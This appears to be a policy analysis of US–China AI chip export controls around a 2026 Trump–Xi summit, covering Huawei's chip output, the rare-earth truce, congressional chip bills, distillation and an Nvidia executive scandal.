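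Other Chinese companies have since done better. Meituan, best known for food delivery, announced in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham judged this feasible and thought the chips were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910Bs or something similar. LongCat is competent but performs below the leading models.

The main drawback of using Chinese chips is that training takes longer. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model the size of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Frequent system failures could extend that to as many as 146 days. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish the run in about five days. The main run may also be only a fifth of the total work, since a company has to test many smaller versions first.

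*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes Huawei's software as "already mature" and predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028, while Epoch AI considers the software years behind Nvidia's. The two assessments may differ partly because Shan and Patel looked at tools that DeepSeek's engineers had written for Huawei's Ascend chips. A company with less engineering talent would find it harder to switch from Nvidia to Huawei, though it can now use some of DeepSeek's code.

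### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei's bigger problem is quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Epoch AI compares their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would do the same work on paper. Huawei's total is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

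High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck, and Huawei still gets much of it from abroad. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 estimate roughly as follows:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
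| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Some of China's "self-reliance" in 2025 and 2026 depended on foreign memory. On these figures, about a third of Huawei's chips depend on it, and only about a sixth have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled the foreign memory before the US restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

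The estimated output of 950DTs would also limit training. Cunningham thinks a company would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year to develop a model on the scale of Kimi K3. If only the 950DT has fast enough memory for this, Huawei's whole 2026 output of that chip would support three to six such projects, with nothing left for running models.

Huawei was short of chips at the time of the summit. Three days before the state dinner, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Shan and Patel wrote in October that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

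Huawei has ambitious plans to catch up. In September 2025 it announced two versions of its Ascend 950 chip for 2026, followed by the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 (Caixin, 2025). To make up for its chips' weakness, it also plans to link 8,192 of them in one system in late 2026 and 15,488 in another a year later, according to Epoch AI. Huawei lacks the best chipmaking machines, so it hopes to match the performance of the most advanced 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 by stacking circuits vertically, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026).

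Huawei brought parts of that schedule forward in September 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), published on 24 September, the day of the state dinner, took the faster schedule into account and still concluded that Huawei would remain about four years behind until 2030. One reason is that Nvidia is improving too. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips use, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that advantage.

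### Horinger and Colossus 2

The same gap shows up in data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much electricity the computers could use, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

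Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 113,000 working Ascend chips, nearly all of them 910Cs. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of Colossus 2. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of it would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Comparing the two sites leaves out most of China's computing power, since Horinger had used only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold, and China also has many Nvidia chips from earlier years. But spreading chips across more sites would not make up for a shortage of them. Colossus 2 alone has the computing power of roughly 1.1 million H100s, more than that of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

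### Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that Chinese chips are either not good enough or too scarce to replace the Nvidia chips Moonshot uses abroad for training.

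The same report said that another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its GLM-5.5 model by the end of the year but might have to wait until 2027 because of the US restrictions that took effect in November. Another cause was that American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which rivals train their models on the answers of the American ones.

American officials were worried about Moonshot before the summit. In July, a White House official said the company had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In August, Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that a US agency was studying how Chinese companies legally rented such chips overseas. In November, researchers found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in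 Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026).

Moonshot's dependence doesn't prove that it couldn't train on Huawei chips, since it may be unable to get enough of them. But Cunningham thought both Moonshot and DeepSeek still kept Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs, which suggests that quality matters too.

It was also easier for Beijing to seem relaxed in September because Chinese developers could train models on Nvidia chips in other countries while Huawei took the orders at home. China's position was weaker than its chipmakers' share of the domestic market suggested, because it depended partly on a gap in the American rules that Washington could close.

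### Protection over imports

The best-supported claim is that Beijing prefers its own chipmakers to better imports. If Chinese companies had been satisfied with Huawei's chips, Beijing would not have needed to discourage them from buying Nvidia's.

The H20 outperformed many Chinese chips when Washington cleared it for sale again in July 2025, according to *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji, 2026). Beijing then opened a security investigation, which led to a de facto import ban. The pattern repeated with the H200. In January 2026, TrendForce expected Chinese cloud companies and server makers to be keen buyers (*China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200*, 2026), yet hardly any of the chips reached China.

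"Protection" covers security as well as Huawei's revenue. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from China's Fudan University, said that the American requirement to test H200s in the United States had raised fears of tampering and hidden access. Paying Washington a share of each sale could also look like accepting American authority over China's supply chain. According to the commentary, China was unlikely to build critical computing systems on supplies it considered insecure.

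Beijing seems willing to protect its chipmakers even if that hurts Chinese AI companies, and tighter American controls make that choice easier. Experts told the news agency AFP in November that the latest restrictions were reducing China's access to chips in the short term but giving it another reason to develop its own (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026).

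### Memory and chipmaking machines

Self-reliance explains why China might not ask for finished American chips such as the H200, which would compete with Huawei's. It explains much less well why China would stay quiet about high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, which Huawei and SMIC need to make better chips. Imported memory would also let Huawei sell more of its Ascend chips.

China reportedly wanted the memory limits relaxed in 2025, and Huawei needed that relief even more in September 2026 because its foreign stockpile was running out. If Xi did not ask for it in Washington, confidence in Chinese chips is probably not the whole reason.

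## What other reasons kept chip controls off the table?

Analysts gave several reasons that do not depend on how good Chinese chips are. China and the United States could each cut off supplies the other needed, so neither wanted to risk the trade truce. Both leaders seem to have expected to be in a stronger position later, and they had two more meetings coming up. They also had Taiwan, tariffs and the Iran war to deal with, while Trump faced midterm elections in November and Xi was preparing for a party congress. The danger of a new round of restrictions explains the most, but it can't explain everything, because Washington had traded chips for rare earths before.

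### How China controls rare earths

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven of these metals. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

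The exporter applies to China's Ministry of Commerce, which reviews the application and grants a licence if it meets the legal requirements. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) describes these steps for dual-use goods going to 16 American organisations on a Chinese export control list. Rare earths come under the same dual-use system. The ministry can therefore reduce supplies by reviewing applications more slowly, without refusing any.

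In October 2025 China announced a second set of controls, which added five more rare earths and some processing equipment and battery materials. The controls also covered certain foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths (Makhana Mornings, *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10*, 2026). The United States uses a similar method to apply its chip rules to factories in Taiwan.

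After the Busan meeting, China suspended its October controls but kept the April ones. It could still slow deliveries of the metals most important for magnets without reviving any suspended rule, although Washington would regard that as breaking the promises made in Busan.

### What the affiliates rule would do

The main American measure in the truce was the affiliates rule. The Entity List normally restricts sales only to the companies it names, so a listed company may be able to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any firm that is at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. BIS would add their stakes together, according to the Federal Register (2025). If one listed company owned 30% of a chip designer and another owned 25%, the designer would face the same restrictions as its owners.

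Under the rule, sellers would have to find out who owned their customers, since BIS would not name every affected firm. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, because some sellers would drop a customer instead of applying.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 (Baker McKenzie, *BIS issues one year suspension of new Affiliates Rule*), ten days before China announced its October controls. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025 for one year, after which it would return automatically. China's suspension was also due to end in November 2026, so both sets of restrictions would return if neither government acted, as *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* (Terzer, 2026) noted in May.

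The two governments did not formally extend the suspensions until November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) appeared on 9 November. China announced its own extension the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, China also extended a pause on its near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

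| Measure | What it restricts | Status after the November extensions |
|---|---|---|
| China's April 2025 controls | Seven rare earths | In force |
| China's October 2025 controls | Five more rare earths, some technology and battery materials, some foreign-made goods | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| China's near-ban on certain minerals | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
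| China's list of 16 American organisations | Dual-use goods | Paused for two months from 10 November |
| US affiliates rule | Sales to firms at least half-owned by listed companies | Paused until 10 January 2027 |

### Why neither side wanted to restart the fight

Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, who advised President Obama on China, saw the Busan deal as a pause in new American pressure in return for rare earths. In *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026), he argued that both governments kept to the truce because neither had "escalation dominance".

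Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser, has a two-part test for economic escalation dominance. A country must supply something its rival needs and can't quickly replace, and it must be able to withstand the rival's retaliation. China meets the first condition with rare earths and the United States meets it with chip technology, but neither can withstand the other's retaliation.

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argued after the May summit in Beijing that Trump wanted deals without disruption to supply chains, Xi wanted stable tariffs, and neither wanted a rupture. Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* argued that new US competitive measures could set off another round of escalation, while holding back looked like accommodating Beijing.

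If mutual restraint was the main reason, Washington should have avoided tightening its chip controls before the summit as well as loosening them. The other explanations give no particular reason to expect it to avoid tightening. The record mostly fits, since BIS added nobody to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. But according to Hass, the administration newly restricted imports of Chinese drones and robotics and sanctioned Chinese companies. It also tightened the chip rules less than two months after Xi's visit, so the fear of retaliation had limits.

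The bigger difficulty is that leverage can lead to a bargain instead of a standoff, as it did over the H20 in 2025. But by September 2026 Washington had already offered the H200, and Hass wrote that Beijing had only recently begun letting several large technology companies buy limited quantities. Any new American concession would have had to involve something more valuable, such as Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment.

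### China's rare-earth deliveries in 2026

American officials also thought China had not delivered the critical minerals it already owed. Greer told the Senate on 22 July that the supply was "not as much as we would want," according to Seth (2026) in *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*. He said the minerals were also arriving too slowly, but that Washington had trade tools, some of them suspended, to make China comply.

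Chinese customs data published just before the summit supported part of this complaint. China shipped 512 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States in August, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026), which drew on a *Financial Times* report. The percentage changes it gives imply the figures for July 2026 and August 2025:

| Month | Magnets shipped to the United States (tonnes) |
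|---|---|
| May 2025, the low point | 46.4 |
| August 2025 | about 590 |
| July 2026 | about 640 |
| August 2026 | 512 |

Shipments were 11 times their level at the worst of the 2025 dispute, but they had fallen by a fifth in a month. The research firm Capital Economics thought China was slowing licence approvals to "test the limits of the truce".

The August figures alone don't prove that. China's magnet exports to Germany fell 22% from a year earlier and those to Japan fell 17%, while exports to the United States fell 13%. China had tightened controls on Japanese companies in a separate dispute over Taiwan, but that doesn't explain the German figure. Approvals may have slowed for everyone, or demand may have weakened. The figures also cover only magnets, not the raw metals or other minerals that American officials had in mind.

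Still, Washington believed China was falling short, and that belief was what mattered for the summit. In its view, Trump had already made concessions in Busan in exchange for these deliveries, and a chip concession would have meant giving up more for the same thing. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, advised the administration to be wary of any new arrangement until China had made measurable progress on its existing promises.

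Fulco reported in October that Trump and Xi had made no progress at the summit on China's mineral restrictions (*US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*). On 6 November, Bessent and Greer told He Lifeng that China must carry out its commitments immediately (AsiaOne, *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*, 2026). Two weeks later, Greer said the pace and volume of rare-earth shipments had to rise before Washington would consider extending the truce past 10 January (EconoTimes, *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension*, 2026).

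### Did both leaders think they could wait?

Trump and Xi each seemed to believe that time was on their side, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times on the day of the talks. Edgard Kagan, a former State Department official, told the agency that Trump expected the United States to grow stronger, advance in AI and find other sources of rare earths. Kagan thought Xi saw America in "hurtling decline". If both leaders expected to be in a stronger position later, neither had much reason to make concessions for a big settlement now.

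Hass found the same confidence in Beijing. China had made Trump retreat in the 2025 trade war and had coped with the energy shock from the Iran war better than many countries. Chinese leaders therefore wanted to keep relations calm, giving up as little as possible, while they built up self-reliance. Trump's team saw stability as a way of "buying time to build US leverage", according to the Atlantic Council's *The myth of US-China stability*.

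The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, offered almost the opposite explanation, arguing that the May summit produced little because both leaders were negotiating from weakness, Trump's political and Xi's economic. Both accounts could be right. Hass himself wrote that Beijing felt more confident about its position against Washington and more worried about its problems at home.

Beijing also had reason to doubt that an American concession would last. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and Hass noted that most of the US national security establishment wants a tougher China policy. Harding cited a July report that even China's May agreement to buy Boeing aircraft was "falling apart" because Beijing feared relying on American support that Washington could later restrict. Relying on American chips would carry the same risk, as the H20 ban had shown.

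Waiting was easier because the Shenzhen and Miami meetings were both less than three months away, so neither leader had to treat Washington as the last chance for a deal.

The leaders put off nearly every hard question, not only chips, which is consistent with low ambition being the reason. The summit settled neither Taiwan nor rare earths, and it left the tariff cuts unfinished. Hass also deserves some credit for his 9 September forecast. He expected a truce extension, Chinese purchases, work on tariff exemptions and perhaps a signal on AI safety. He thought Xi would ask for "continuing forbearance" on technology restrictions, which suggests a request for no new ones.

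The length of the truce fits less well with the idea that both governments were playing for time. China had indicated that it wanted an extension until the end of Trump's term, as one would expect if it were. American officials preferred three to six months because China had been slow to keep its promises, and they got two months. If Trump had simply wanted to wait, a longer truce would have suited him too. His officials seem to have wanted a deadline that would keep pressure on Beijing.

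### Taiwan, tariffs and the Iran war

In *Symbolic Summit Carries Vital Political Meaning*, written before the May summit, Su (2026) of the Shanghai Institutes of International Studies expected Beijing to focus on trade, technology and Taiwan, including relief from high-tech export controls. Su thought Trump would want to sell beef, Boeing aircraft and soybeans and to secure rare earths. Relief from chip controls was therefore among China's goals, but Taiwan ranked higher. Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue" in May, according to the Chinese account that Terzer cites.

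Keeping an American arms package for Taiwan on hold may also have seemed more urgent to Xi than looser chip rules, and more achievable. By September, Harding reported, a White House review was holding up the package, which was worth more than $14 billion, and Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip".

Harding considered Iran the US administration's main national security concern. The war was almost seven months old when Xi arrived. Washington wanted Beijing to press Iran to accept American terms, and was sanctioning people and companies in China and Hong Kong that it accused of supporting Tehran. Terzer noted that US sanctions on Chinese oil refineries had already led China to use its law against foreign sanctions for the first time.

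Tariffs were also unsettled because the US Supreme Court had overturned many of Trump's tariffs in February, which made the rates on Chinese goods vary more than before. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) had already described the May agenda as covering only a fraction of the relationship, with Iran given higher priority and the two sides seeking a communication channel on AI rather than addressing the underlying competition. The September results on AI followed the same pattern.

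The leaders probably did not just run out of time, since their governments dealt with coal, cosmetics and two pandas. A more plausible explanation is that each government could ask for only a limited number of favours. If so, Xi should have pressed hardest on Taiwan and Trump on Iran and trade. Xi did raise Taiwan, and Iran appeared on both governments' lists. This limit might explain why China saved its strongest requests for other subjects, but Greer's description of advanced chips as crown jewels suggests that Washington would have refused a request on chips even with fewer other subjects to discuss.

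### The midterms and the party congress

The Associated Press wrote that Trump's Republican Party was struggling to keep control of Congress in the November midterm elections and that more economic disruption would make that harder. The Lowy Institute had already pointed to unpopular tariffs, farmers hurt by Chinese retaliation, and inflation driven by the Iran war. Trump therefore had good reason to protect the truce and look for farm sales he could show to voters.

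Looser chip controls offered voters much less, and Congress was already considering bills to tighten them. Hass wrote that Trump had also faced political criticism at home for approving H200 exports, a concession that had so far led to few sales.

Domestic opposition made another chip concession politically risky, but it probably could not have stopped Trump if he had badly wanted one. He had already taken that risk with the H200, which his administration was still clearing for Chinese buyers six months before the election. BIS can also change its rules without a vote in Congress.

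Xi's deadline was further away, at the Communist Party's next congress in autumn 2027, when Hass expected him to seek a fourth term as leader. Xi wanted stable relations with Washington before then, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). He was also dealing with a slowing economy, high youth unemployment and local government debt.

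Xi's anti-corruption campaign may also have mattered. Hass cited a CSIS count of 101 senior military officers dismissed or missing since 2022, roughly half of the top ranks, and wrote that the campaign had also removed many of the officials who handle economic and foreign policy. Officials who fear a purge are less likely to propose a bold exchange, such as guaranteed rare-earth supplies for access to chipmaking machines. But China was bold enough to seek a truce until January 2029, which would have carried Xi safely past the congress without reopening the argument over chips.

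## What did Congress and others in Washington want done about chip controls?

Leading members of both parties in Congress wanted tighter chip controls written into law, where Trump could not easily trade them away. When Xi visited, supporters were trying to add three bills to the annual defence bill, but it was delayed until after the midterm elections. The White House said its controls were already rigorous, and most of the AI industry lobbied against new ones. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill, though they had not yet published the final text.

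### The argument during Xi's visit

On 23 September, the day Xi landed, the Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about Xi's meeting with Trump. Roll Call reported that they wanted Republicans to allow votes on the export control bills. Schumer said Trump "could take action today" to keep advanced AI hardware and software out of China's hands. He was right about the hardware at least, because BIS can change its chip rules without Congress.

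Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law, instead of leaving it to talks between the administration and China that included technology executives. The day before Nvidia's Jensen Huang sat at Trump's table for the state dinner, she said he "should be nowhere near the negotiating table".

Kush Desai, a White House spokesperson, replied that the same Democrats had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas. He called Trump's export controls the most rigorous in modern history. Nvidia did sell China chips designed to fit the limits under Biden. But Schumer had accused Trump of *negotiating away* controls, which the Biden administration had refused to do and the Trump administration had done with the H20 in 2025. Desai's claim about rigour is also hard to reconcile with the January rule, which made it easier to sell China the H200.

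The two parties disagreed less about the bills than about Trump. Republicans had sponsored or co-sponsored the bills and had agreed to put them in a manager's amendment, a large package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill offer together. The conservative Heritage Foundation's advice before the summit was also close to the Democrats' position, with Harding urging Trump to preserve American leverage on technology instead of trading it for short-term stability.

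### The main bills

| Bill | Leading sponsors | What it would do | Progress by Xi's visit | Position on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Jim Banks, Brian Mast | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and let Congress block other sales | Through a House committee, 42–2 | In the planned defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton | Track advanced chips after export | A similar bill through the same committee, 42–0 | In the planned defence bill |
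| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts, Chuck Schumer, Jim Risch, Andy Kim | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | In the Senate's planned amendment | In the planned defence bill |
| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks, John Moolenaar | Give American buyers priority | Left out of the previous year's defence bill | Not among the three |

All of these sponsors are Republicans except Schumer and Kim.

### The AI Overwatch Act

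The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act on 21 January 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect. According to Lawfare, the bill would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to hostile countries, giving it the same oversight it has of arms sales. The White House's AI adviser criticised the bill, while much of the national security establishment praised it.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting, lists three main parts of the version planned for the defence bill. The first would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The second would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The third, which Senator Dave McCormick supports, deals with remote access to chips in foreign data centres.

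The ban would change little at first, because BIS already refuses Blackwell sales to China by default. It would mainly limit the president, since Trump could not offer Blackwell chips to Xi in a trade deal unless Congress changed the law. But if the 18 months began at the end of 2026, the ban could end in mid-2028, about half a year before Trump leaves office.

The 30-day window may also give Congress less power to block sales than it appears to. To stop an arms sale, Congress generally has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If the same procedure applied to chips, a determined president could usually get a sale through. But the administration would have to tell Congress beforehand and defend the sale, which could discourage an unpopular one.

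### The Chip Security Act

Cotton's bill would require advanced chips to have a way to track their location. Exporters would have to notify the government if a chip went somewhere other than its intended destination or if someone tampered with it. This would fill a gap left by the January rule's laboratory test.

By December the requirement had become, in Faisal's words, "location tracking or inventory monitoring". This suggests the Commerce Department could accept regular stock checks in place of a tracking feature in the chip. Stock checks might be easier to introduce, but they depend more on the honesty of whoever does the counting. Neither method would reveal much about remote access, because a chip rented remotely stays where its seller expects it to be.

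The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, ran the main industry campaign against the bill. In a letter to congressional leaders on 3 September, industry groups led by the council argued that "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology was harmful. Foreign customers might stop trusting American chips even if the tracking worked as promised.

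Fudan University's commentary described Chinese fears of tampering, which are some evidence for this. A customer in Malaysia or the Gulf could have similar worries, but for now it would struggle to find another supplier, since Huawei cannot meet demand even in China.

Nvidia itself has since weakened the industry's case. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia evidently thinks its customers will put up with some tracking. But it was under heavy political pressure at the time, and some customers may mind a supplier's software less than a tracker required by the US government.

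### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, to give the MATCH Act its full name, is about the machines that make chips. It would work in three steps:

1. The Commerce and State Departments would ask allied governments to stop their companies from supplying certain equipment to chipmakers in hostile countries.
2. The allies would have 150 days to bring their export controls into line.
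3. If an ally did not, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's equipment makers.

The companies most affected would be ASML of the Netherlands, whose lithography machines print circuits on silicon, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. If the 150 days began on 31 December 2026, the two governments would have until 30 May 2027.

The best argument for the MATCH Act is that American controls achieve much less if China can buy similar machines elsewhere, because American manufacturers lose the sale and China still gets the equipment. BIS currently leaves some allied governments to decide what their companies may sell, and the bill would set them a deadline.

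The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. In their September letter, the industry groups also argued that the bill would undermine American diplomacy. That argument has some force, because Washington needs allied officials to enforce the rules, and they may cooperate less willingly under threat. But without a deadline, an ally can keep negotiating while its companies keep selling.

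Negotiators have already softened one part of the bill. An earlier version would have banned ASML and similar companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but they would now need American permission instead. Chip factories need regular maintenance and spare parts to keep their machines running. How much the change helps ASML will depend on how BIS reviews the applications, since a presumption of denial would be close to the original ban.

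On the morning Trump arrived in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry called the MATCH Act further evidence of "malicious blocking and suppression", according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. China objected again in July, when senators moved to add the three bills to the defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described that move as a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

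Beijing was therefore protesting loudly about chipmaking machines, which it still needs, while it turned down most of the H200s on offer.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. House members introduced their version on 30 October 2025, hours after Trump said he had discussed China's access to Nvidia processors with Xi in Busan, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025). Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, called the bill "an America First Chip Policy".

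The bill has obvious appeal when American companies are also short of chips. But Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep it out of last year's defence bill. Banks said at a Senate hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

The idea partly survives in the January rule's protection for American orders, but that is weaker than a law, because BIS could remove it.

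### Would tighter controls preserve the American lead?

Supporters of the bills want different things from AI. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told the 3 December hearing that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. They agree on chip controls because both want to keep American AI technology from the Chinese military.

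Their best evidence is China's shortage of computing power. If Moonshot is right about how much it needs its overseas chips, closing the remaining routes to American chips would slow China's best companies within months, well before Huawei could replace the lost supply.

Opponents say the controls would hurt American companies and help Chinese ones. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued for a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) without measures that would harm the AI chip industry. Industry groups warned that the new controls would stifle innovation and hand leadership in AI to foreign competitors, an argument similar to Huang's that the controls help Huawei.

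The immediate commercial cost of a Blackwell ban looks small because Nvidia already excludes data-centre computing in China from its forecasts. Faisal reports that the company still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, about 2% of its total revenue. The ban would remove Nvidia's chance to sell Blackwell chips there later if both governments came to allow it.

Huang's warning about Huawei is harder to dismiss, but it applies mainly to controls on finished chips. The MATCH Act would make it harder for Huawei's manufacturers to expand and take the customers Nvidia had lost. Controlling both chips and the machines that make them is a more coherent policy than a chip ban alone, but it would still depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation and would give China another reason to develop its own machines.

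Among American AI companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a notable exception to the lobbying campaign, Roll Call reported, citing Axios.

### Could Washington trade chips for safety commitments?

Another approach would be to relax some controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. The Biden administration had refused such a trade around the time of the Geneva talks.

The best case for such a deal starts with AI risks that cross borders. A Chinese model that could help someone attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon would endanger Americans too, however far ahead their own companies were. Chips and chipmaking machines are among the few things Washington could offer that Beijing might value enough to accept outside testing of its models. Without such an offer, the AI Dialogue may produce little more than an exchange of views.

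Under this bargain, China would keep any chips it received but could stop honouring a safety commitment at any time, and the United States might not find out. Advanced chips would also increase the risk if China used them to build the systems the agreement was supposed to restrain. Harding's advice that Washington should judge the summit by whether China carried out its commitments, not by the number of new agreements, is especially relevant here.

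A more careful version would release chips in stages and only after inspections, perhaps with the tracking the Chip Security Act would require. Even this might not work, because Beijing turned down the H200 and might not give up much for more of those chips. It might instead ask for chipmaking equipment, which Congress is moving to restrict more tightly.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can also benefit from American AI without getting the chips. In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to a rival's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This can save a lot of computing, because the rival has already done the work needed to make its model give good answers.

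If Chinese models are good partly because they learned from American ones through distillation, their quality is weaker evidence that chip controls have failed. But chip controls alone will not preserve the American lead if a company can copy enough of a model's abilities by asking it ordinary questions.

A Chinese company that copies a model through distillation still needs chips to train its own model and run it for customers. Distillation also works best when there is a better model to copy, so a company relying on it may struggle to take the lead. Chip controls and measures against distillation could therefore reinforce each other.

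The possible delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 model fits this view, because The Business Times attributed it to both chip restrictions and better defences against distillation. The two happened together, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. They also require different remedies: an American AI company can close suspicious accounts or limit how many questions a customer may ask, but a tracker on an Nvidia chip in Singapore does not protect a model's answers. The three bills, as Faisal describes them, do not specifically address distillation.

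### How the Nvidia scandal changed the debate

On 8 November Huang, the bills' best-known opponent, admitted to an affair. Press reports identified the woman as Alice Huang, then an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over possible diversion of Nvidia chips (Mollenkamp 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). US officials believe she spied for China. Huang says he never had any indication that she was a spy and does not believe that Megaspeed diverted chips.

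Huang resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia soon reinstated him after a push from Trump, which ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) called unusual. Trump said there were no national security concerns. Many in Congress disagreed, and on 1 December House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.

Moolenaar directly linked the affair to chip policy. He said Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion". It made Huang's case against the controls much harder for politicians to repeat, but it doesn't show whether his economic arguments are right, since someone with no such connection could make the same ones.

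At the public hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded to Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Supporters of the Chip Security Act had been making the same point. Huang also said he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers were not sending chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Both statements could be true if the smuggling happens further down the chain of sales, but then checking Nvidia's direct customers is not enough.

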